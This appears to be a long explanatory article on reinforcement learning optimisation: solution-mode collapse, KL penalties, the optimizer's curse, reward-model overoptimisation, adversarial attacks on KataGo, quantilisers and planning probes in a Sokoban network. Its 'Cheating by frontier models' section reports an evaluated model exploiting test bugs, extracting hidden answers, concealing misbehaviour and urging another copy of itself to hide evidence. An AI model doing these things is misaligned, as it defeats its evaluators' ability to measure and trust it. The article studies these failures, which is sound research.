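Suppose a policy gives B a probability of 0.6, C 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.2, and the reward is 1 for either path and 0 for a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.8, so B and C each have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, so B's lead over C grows although C is just as good. If B and C had exactly equal probabilities, the rate would be zero. In practice, chance soon makes one of them more likely, as it did when the untrained courier happened to try B and not C.

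Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. Exponential growth would require the rate to stay at 0.08 or rise. With all-or-nothing rewards, however, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 minus the accuracy, so the rate equals

(p(B) − p(C)) × (1 − accuracy)

This approaches zero as the accuracy approaches 100%. If wrong answers count as a single option, solving the equations for the example gives these ratios:

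| Accuracy | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 99% | 10 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 31 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 95 to 1 |

At a constant rate of 0.08, the ratio would be 164 to 1 after 50 units of training time. With the fading rate, it is about 10 to 1 and then grows roughly with the square root of time. This growth has no limit, but if training stops at 90% accuracy, the model has lost little of its variety. GRPO speeds up this process by dividing every advantage by the same standard deviation, which does not change the ratio at a given accuracy.

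The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which counteracts the drift. The penalty deducts more from an answer whose share has grown beyond its share in the reference model. In this idealised setting, long enough training with any positive β would bring the ratio back to 3 to 1. But the effect can be very weak. At β = 0.001, when the ratio has risen to 10 to 1, the deduction for B is only 0.0012 larger than the deduction for C.

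Training can also favour one solution because there are more ways to reach it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early on, but by the end it went almost exclusively to the destination with 35 paths, even though the training included a bonus for randomness.

### How much variety language models lose

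d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this loss in language models. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They built a benchmark called ModeBench from problems that have several correct solutions. Its five domains are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra, and choosing ingredients under constraints. For each answer, an automatic checker reports whether it is correct and, if so, which solution mode it belongs to. A solution mode is one of the distinct correct solutions to a problem, so the same solution in different words counts only once. Each domain has five levels of difficulty, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level.

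The number of distinct correct answers in a sample would be a poor measure of variety, because it also rises with accuracy. ModeBench instead uses the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q²

where q is a solution's share of the correct answers. With B and C at 3 to 1, the shares are 75% and 25% and the diversity is 0.375. At 10 to 1 it is about 0.17, and it is zero if every correct answer is the same.

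The researchers tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the first three levels, these models were correct 99.1% of the time, with an average diversity of 0.232. Among models with under 2 billion weights, the most varied had a diversity of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts correctly. On problems with up to 355 solutions, the frontier models produced fewer than 1.5 effective modes, a count that gives little weight to rare solutions.

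GPT-5.6 Sol coloured each of 128 graphs eight times. All 1,024 colourings were valid, but there were only 1.16 different ones per graph on average. Taking more samples added few new solutions. Python problems had several hundred possible solutions on average, but about 500 attempts at each produced between one and four of them. Different models produced different solutions, so two models together covered more solutions than either did alone.

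D'Aliberti and colleagues did not test versions of the frontier models from before reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of the models' uniformity comes from that training. They could compare small open models before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods in each of the five domains, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

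### Why variety falls even if the model stays close to the original

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports a finding that seems to conflict with this one. The paper compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. The researchers trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's performance on unrelated tests, even without an explicit KL penalty. The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot, and reinforcement learning produced smaller divergences.

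They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, that policy chooses B 75% of the time and C 25% of the time. Training that reached this policy would keep the original variety among correct answers.

However, the experiments show only that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original policy than supervised fine-tuning does. The KL divergence from the original is 0.22 for the 75–25 policy, 0.51 for a policy that always takes B, and 1.61 for one that always takes C. Supervised fine-tuning on data containing only path C would therefore move the policy much further than reinforcement learning that collapsed onto B. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting on other tasks, and losing path C does not harm performance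 on those.

One experiment suggests that reinforcement learning does not reach the correct policy closest to the original one. A small network was given a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Reinforcement learning made the network forget less than supervised training on one arbitrary set of correct labels. But supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the set of correct labels calculated to be closest to the network's original answers.

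Their theorem is harder to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' equation, since both describe policy-gradient training. The theorem treats training as alternating between two complete steps, first keeping only the correct answers in their current proportions and then fitting a new policy to them. One round gives B exactly 75% and C exactly 25%. Real training takes only a small step towards that target before it samples again. That step pushes B three times as hard as C, so B's share of the next target is above 75%, and the drift accumulates over later steps.

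The theorem also applies only to policies that the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how restrictive this can be, using a toy model that writes three symbols, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and third symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses the third symbol based only on the second. To be correct every time, it must therefore make the second symbol reveal the first, for instance by writing the same symbol three times. A model that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, one for each middle symbol.

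Dymetman trained this model with different KL penalties, starting from an original model that was correct about 35% of the time:

| Penalty weight β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

Without the restriction, the best policy under a very weak penalty would be correct almost every time and keep the original model's proportions across all nine correct sequences. The trained model instead became more uniform as the penalty weakened.

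For example, suppose the courier's network can mix B and C in the original proportions only if it makes a mistake on 1% of trips, but can take B every time without mistakes. The mixture loses 0.01 in average reward but stays closer to the reference policy. Once β falls below about 0.03, the mixture's lower KL penalty no longer offsets the lost reward, so always taking B scores higher overall.

The restriction in Dymetman's example explains why six correct sequences were lost, but not why the remaining three collapsed to one, since a model that repeats its first symbol could still produce all three in any proportion. Dymetman also found collapse at low β in a model that had access to both earlier symbols and so could represent the ideal policy. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty reduced that collapse considerably, so the path of training must have affected the result.

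He presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction. The experiment with 1s and 2s suggests that limited representation is not always the main cause, because a language model can easily represent a mixture of two short answers. The pull towards whichever answer is ahead explains that result better. For longer answers, such as programs, both causes may contribute, and the ModeBench results do not distinguish between them.

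### Ways to keep several solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues add a replay step to training. For each problem, the program stores the first correct example of every solution mode that the model finds. Extra updates then raise the probability of the stored examples, with equal weight for each, however often the model has found them. A rare solution no longer has to turn up in new samples to stay in the policy.

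In tests with a model of 0.5 billion weights, a training method called MaxRL, combined with replay, produced 1.9 times as many effective modes as Dr. GRPO without replay. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was also 90% higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay, because the training method also changed. On graph colouring at the second level of difficulty, adding replay alone increased the number of effective modes from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 with MaxRL.

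The extra variety was useful when the task changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model, removed an option such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left. But replay can't preserve a solution that the model never finds. A strong KL penalty can also preserve variety, but only as much as the reference model has. A penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity reduced accuracy on average across three domains, although it did better than replay on Python and ingredient problems, where the original model was already varied.

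Sinha and colleagues change the reward through inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In a group of ten answers with six Bs, two Cs and two wrong answers, each B earns 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 and each C earns 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The average across all ten answers is 2, so B has an advantage of −0.33 and C has +3. Training therefore makes B less likely, even though it is correct, until B and C are equally common.

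They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known, finite set of valid answers. The trained models found these shares of the valid answers:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Their results in drug design are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard method found one high-scoring molecule, while inverse scaling found 1,478. But GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 molecules for the same standard method on a task with the same name, so the two set-ups must have differed.

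Inverse scaling aims for shares proportional to the rewards, so when the solutions are not equally good, it still chooses the worse ones some of the time. With rewards of 12, 10 and 10, the courier would take the best route on only 37.5% of its trips. The method also relies on estimating each outcome's share from a small group. In the task of inferring causes, the models found only 17.6% of the valid answers when trained with groups of four.

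GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which keeps the KL penalty and adds a bonus for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The bonus is β × log(p(z)/p(y)), where p is the probability under the reference model, y is the answer, and z is the most probable good answer in the batch. Path C is a third as probable as B, so at β = 0.01 its bonus is 0.01 × log 3, or 0.011. This exactly offsets B's higher probability under the reference model, so the best policy takes both paths equally often.

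In many runs of the experiment with 1s and 2s, MARA produced a model that gave both answers about equally often and still formatted them correctly. In a test of creative answers, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 with ordinary training to 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the form of the KL penalty. A measure of difference in meaning did not improve. MARA compares complete texts, so its target still favours a solution that can be written in many ways.

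*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that preserves the original proportions instead of making them equal. An ordinary KL penalty also pulls the model's accuracy back towards the reference model's. The proposed penalty compares the two models only on their correct answers, so the model can become more accurate without increasing the penalty. In theory, the best policy always answers correctly and keeps B and C at 3 to 1.

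Replay and inverse scaling need a checker that can recognise when two answers are the same solution. This is easy for graph colourings but much harder for essays. Two solutions that pass the checker also aren't necessarily equally desirable, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an alternative may be riskier or more expensive. If path C runs past a dog that bites, the owner would do better to account for that risk in the score than to train the robot to use both paths.

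## What goes wrong when a flawed score is optimised hard?

Suppose the courier can choose between ten paths around the flower bed, each worth exactly 10 points. Its program has to estimate the travel times, so each score contains a random error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The program picks the path with the highest score, which usually has a large positive error. On average, that path scores about 11.5 points, which overestimates its value by about 1.5.

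Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens whenever someone takes uncertain estimates at face value and picks the highest. The estimates can be free of bias and the chosen option will still be worth less than its estimate on average, because selection favours errors in one direction. The expected overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Winner's expected overestimate, in standard deviations |
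|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

When candidates' scores are normally distributed, the expected highest score grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. One formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

If the candidates are equally good, the program loses nothing by taking the winner, although the winner's score will overestimate its value. When the candidates differ, the best one often wins because it is better, and the overestimate shrinks. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the program picks the best 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper put the overestimate in the one-standard-deviation case at only 0.22, because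 of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

The curse leads to worse decisions when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the robot knows one path well and correctly scores it at 10. Ten other paths, which it has never driven, are each worth 9, and its scores for them have errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each unfamiliar path has a 37% chance of scoring above 10, so at least one does 99% of the time, and the robot takes a worse path than the one it knows.

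Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical option of its kind. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the adjustment is

adjusted score = average + (score − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If the unfamiliar paths vary around 9 with a standard deviation of 1, a path with a score of 13.6 has an adjusted score of 9 + 4.6 × 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 9.46, and the robot keeps to the path it knows. The owner has to know roughly how large the errors are, and the errors have to be random.

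### Scores that stop tracking the goal

In this simple model, noise makes the real gain from optimisation smaller than the gain in the score, but never turns it into a loss. If true values and errors vary equally, the real gain is half the gain in the score, however high the score goes. Two other kinds of error can make the true result fall while the score rises.

A score may track the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a scorer trained on answers where the longer ones are always better. The scorer learns to rate longer answers higher without limit, so a system that maximises its score keeps writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

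An input can also exploit a fault in the scorer. For example, a program that reads the expected answers from the test files passes every test without solving the problem. Averaging more scores from the same scorer reduces noise but doesn't fix either error.

Gao and colleagues measured how far language models can be optimised against a reward model before their answers get worse. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the results. They optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored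 the answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n sampling, this has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving each answer a rank u, the share of the original model's answers that score lower. The original model produces all ranks equally often. Best-of-n multiplies the frequency of rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n samples can be the winner and the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n's answers, or log n + (n − 1) × the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If every answer had the same score, the program would choose at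 random and the divergence would be zero.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (c₁ − c₂d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (c₁ − c₂ log d)

The constant c₁ sets the initial gain and c₂ sets how soon the decline begins, and each method has its own values. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = c₁ ÷ 2c₂. With invented constants of 1 and 0.2, the curve gives these results:

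| Samples n | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to lose everything it had gained. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

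Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

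"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mostly to optimisation reaching extreme outputs, where the proxy is no longer accurate, because simple random noise in the proxy could not make the gold score fall. However, the gold model is itself a neural network similar to the proxies, and the experiment leaves out any difference between what judges prefer and what people actually want. The paper also considers its models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warns that the curves might not hold for models that could.

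The same pattern appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on human comparisons without first training a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The curve's prediction error was half that of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers cannot fully explain it.

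### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a model in the region where its scorer is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises, so extreme values are rare but more common than in a bell curve, which has light tails.

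Suppose a scorer sometimes gives a worthless answer an enormous score. In the heavy-tailed case, let the original model's chance of an answer scoring above t be 1/t³. In the light-tailed case, let it be e⁻ᵗ. Training now makes these answers just common enough to add at least 10 points to the average score:

| Score of the worthless answers | How often the trained model gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
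|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, gaining the 10 points takes about 10 units of divergence, however extreme the answers are. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed shrinks towards zero as the answers become more extreme, so a KL penalty of any fixed weight has almost no effect. The trained model has a much higher average score but is no more useful than the original, because it behaves like the original almost all the time and its few new answers are worthless. Kwa and colleagues call such optimisation "catastrophic", meaning that it achieves nothing.

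They also proved that relaxing the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit if errors and true values are independent, both have light tails, and the true values have no upper limit.

Their own tests suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem. They examined two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 2. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although one model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that one of the models overrated. If 1% of answers had used the best sequence they found, the average score would have risen by only about 0.02, while divergence would have risen by 13.35 units. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

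Of the two assumptions, that errors are light-tailed and that they are independent of an answer's true value, independence is less likely to hold. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall, which should not happen if both assumptions hold. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones. Errors can depend on true value even when the scorer is unbiased. Suppose it makes large errors on mediocre answers and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that it badly overrates, and selecting for even higher scores still picks mediocre answers.

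The theorem for heavy tails also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. If a model gives an answer once in a billion attempts, it will probably never produce that answer during training, so it cannot learn from it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence. They think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as some do.

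A reward with an upper limit cannot have a heavy tail, so the theorem does not apply to the pass-or-fail rewards that developers use for mathematics and programming. Such a reward can still favour an exploit. Suppose a model solves half its tasks honestly and has a one-in-a-million chance of using a trick that always passes. Using the trick every time would raise its average reward by 0.5. The divergence would be log(1,000,000), or 13.8, so a penalty weight of 0.001 would subtract only 0.014. A limit can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program whose reward has upper and lower limits has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

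### Beating a program that searches

Search can fail to correct a bad estimate, even though looking further ahead lets a program check its first impression. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. It could beat KataGo even when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, compared with the 800 AlphaZero used during training.

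One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack unaided and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs, so it does not depend on a computer's precision.

The search probably fails because it uses the same network to evaluate the end of every line it examines. If the network overrates nearly every position in which the ring is in danger, averaging its evaluations does not remove the error. The search detects the error only if it reaches the capture.

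KataGo's developer added positions from attacks of this kind to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by adapting an earlier attacker to the repaired versions:

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May version had also trained on positions from the attack that beat the December version, but a new attacker could still beat it with a larger, oblong ring. The attacks used different shapes inside the ring, all of which a person could easily handle. The new attackers won less often than the original attacker had against KataGo before it was trained against such attacks, so the training may have reduced the range of attacks that work without eliminating them.

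In these games, an opponent searched for the program's errors. When a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, the language model takes the opponent's role, because training reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. This happens even though nobody is looking for errors or intending to deceive.

### Cheating by frontier models

Tests of a model's abilities are scores too, and a model that exploits them can make its abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

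METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

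| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a flaw. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding an answer key as equivalent to days of programming. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

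METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a low rate of reward hacking in o3's training, but they looked at different tasks from METR's, so the two results cannot show a trend. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4 a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with exploits counted. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so these numbers need confirmation from METR.

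METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported incidents including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. It partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions there. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

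METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. If developers train or select models for a low rate of detected cheating, that rate becomes another score to optimise, and a model can lower it either by cheating less or by hiding the cheating.

### Stopping before the score fails

Given the curves that Gao and colleagues found, an obvious precaution is to stop training near the peak of the gold score. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

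A developer can't use the proxy score to find the peak and stop there, because the score continues to rise past it. Gao and colleagues could consult the gold model at every step, but a developer has to either pay people to judge samples or use smaller experiments to predict the peak. An exploit that works on only a few kinds of question can also go unnoticed when the average is good.

Developers can instead renew the scorer during training by collecting human judgements of the model's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. Under the curve for reinforcement learning, dividing the same total distance d into m equal rounds would add c₂ × d × log m to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Even then, renewing the scorer only delays the decline and does not reduce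 ordinary noise. The repairs to KataGo worked the same way and had the same limitation, since each new round of training data covered attacks that researchers had already found.

### Choosing an action that is good enough

A different proposal is to use a satisficer, which accepts any action whose score reaches a threshold instead of looking for the best one. It seems less likely than a maximiser to choose a strange plan to gain the last fraction of a point.

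But a threshold excludes only low scores. In the courier's original problem, route A scores 12, A2 scores 11, and B and C score 10 each. With a threshold of 10, all four are acceptable, including A and A2, which crush flowers. Raising the threshold to 11 leaves only A and A2. If a plan that takes over the whole street scored a million, it would be acceptable at either threshold.

A satisficer might build a maximiser, since this can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. A high threshold also brings back the problem of errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavy tails, options above a very high threshold are on average no better than options chosen without looking at the score.

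A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it picks among the acceptable actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this choice explicit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser.

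This rule comes with a guarantee. Since the quantiliser draws from a fraction q of the base distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) ÷ q

A quantiliser that uses the top 10% (q = 0.1) causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1% causes at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody has listed the harms or included them in the score. If a careful driver crosses the flower bed once in 1,000 trips, a quantiliser based on that driver with q = 0.1 crosses it at most once in 100 trips.

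The quantiliser's guarantee still holds in the heavy-tailed example, where the KL penalty fails. Training there raised the frequency of worthless answers from one in a billion to one in a hundred, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most one in a hundred million. The KL penalty limits the average departure from the original model, so very rare answers can still become far more common.

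Best-of-n sampling provides a similar bound, because an answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, and its chance of appearing is at most n times its original probability. Under the same limit, the quantiliser scores higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a random answer from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. MIRI reports Taylor's more general result that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this sense.

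The protection depends on the quality of the base distribution. Take the courier's earlier reference policy, with A and A2 at 10% each, B at 60% and C at 20%. With q = 0.5, the quantiliser takes each of the two flower-crushing routes on 20% of trips, which doubles the damage. With q = 0.1, it takes route A every time. Its answer to the objection about building a maximiser also depends on the base distribution, which must make delegating to one very unlikely. A base distribution of ordinary human actions may also contain few solutions to a problem that people cannot solve.

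MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the bound on how much likelier an action can become multiplies with each decision. If a robot makes 20 decisions and picks from the top 10% each time, a sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Each step may look normal even though no person would carry out the whole sequence. Quantilising over complete plans brings the factor back to 10, but the robot then has to commit to a plan before it sees how the early steps turn out.

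## Do game-playing networks search inside themselves?

A search program compares its options in readable code, but a trained network has only weights. These might store a suitable response to each kind of situation, or carry out a procedure that works out where several moves lead and chooses between them. Researchers have looked for such procedures mainly in game-playing networks, because games have clearly defined moves and a computer can usually determine which ones are right.

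### How to test for a hidden plan

A running network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from them. If a probe can predict from the current activations which way the network will turn five moves later, the activations contain that information. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. Researchers also train a probe on the network's raw input to check whether its predictions are less accurate.

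A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its actions. A probe could probably read the colour of flowers in a courier robot's camera view from its network's activations, even if the robot drives past red and yellow flowers in the same way. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. They can set activations to zero (ablation), push them in a chosen direction (steering), or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (patching).

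A network that relies on simple stored rules, such as "attack two pieces at once with the knight", does not need to represent its own later moves. If a network does represent them, and changing that representation changes its current move, this is evidence of look-ahead. Search also requires comparing alternatives, so changing the network's assessment of one alternative should sometimes change the move it chooses.

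### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that learned the game well by model-free training. The reward was 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step.

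The DRC arranges its activations in grids, called channels, that match the board square by square. The standard version has three layers of 32 channels each, runs through all three layers three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move.

The network behaved as if it planned. It rivalled MuZero, which searches with a learned model, and its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the opening position ten times before its first move. But many learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network of the same design and examined its activations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

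For every square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 adjustable numbers, 32 for each of the five possible answers (four directions and "never"). The probes did far better than ones that read the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

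The routes improved with time. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five steps of a level, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately, as if the network were still working on its plan. In some levels, the network seemed to start with a direct route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one.

The researchers also used the probes to rewrite the plan. For each answer k, a probe multiplies the activations g at a square by a list of weights w(k) and adds up the results. The intervention adds the same list to the activations:

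g′ = g + w(k)

This necessarily raises the probe's total for answer k by the sum of the squared weights. The experiment tests whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They wrote "never" on squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The routes were for the player in one set of levels and for a box in the other. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

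| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size sometimes had the desired effect too, and their success varied widely. Changes made using the trained probes did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the plan drives the network's behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came from inspecting individual levels.

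### How the network builds a route

An earlier study of a DRC found a plan but no sign that the network compared several plans by value. Some of the same researchers have since traced how the plan forms, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes, and the researchers call these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

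Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the player has made the earlier one.

To test this reading, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could recompute from a single observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

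The network builds its routes with kernels, which are small patterns of weights that it applies at every square. The process has four parts, which overlap in time:

1. Starting: kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate the path channels on nearby squares.
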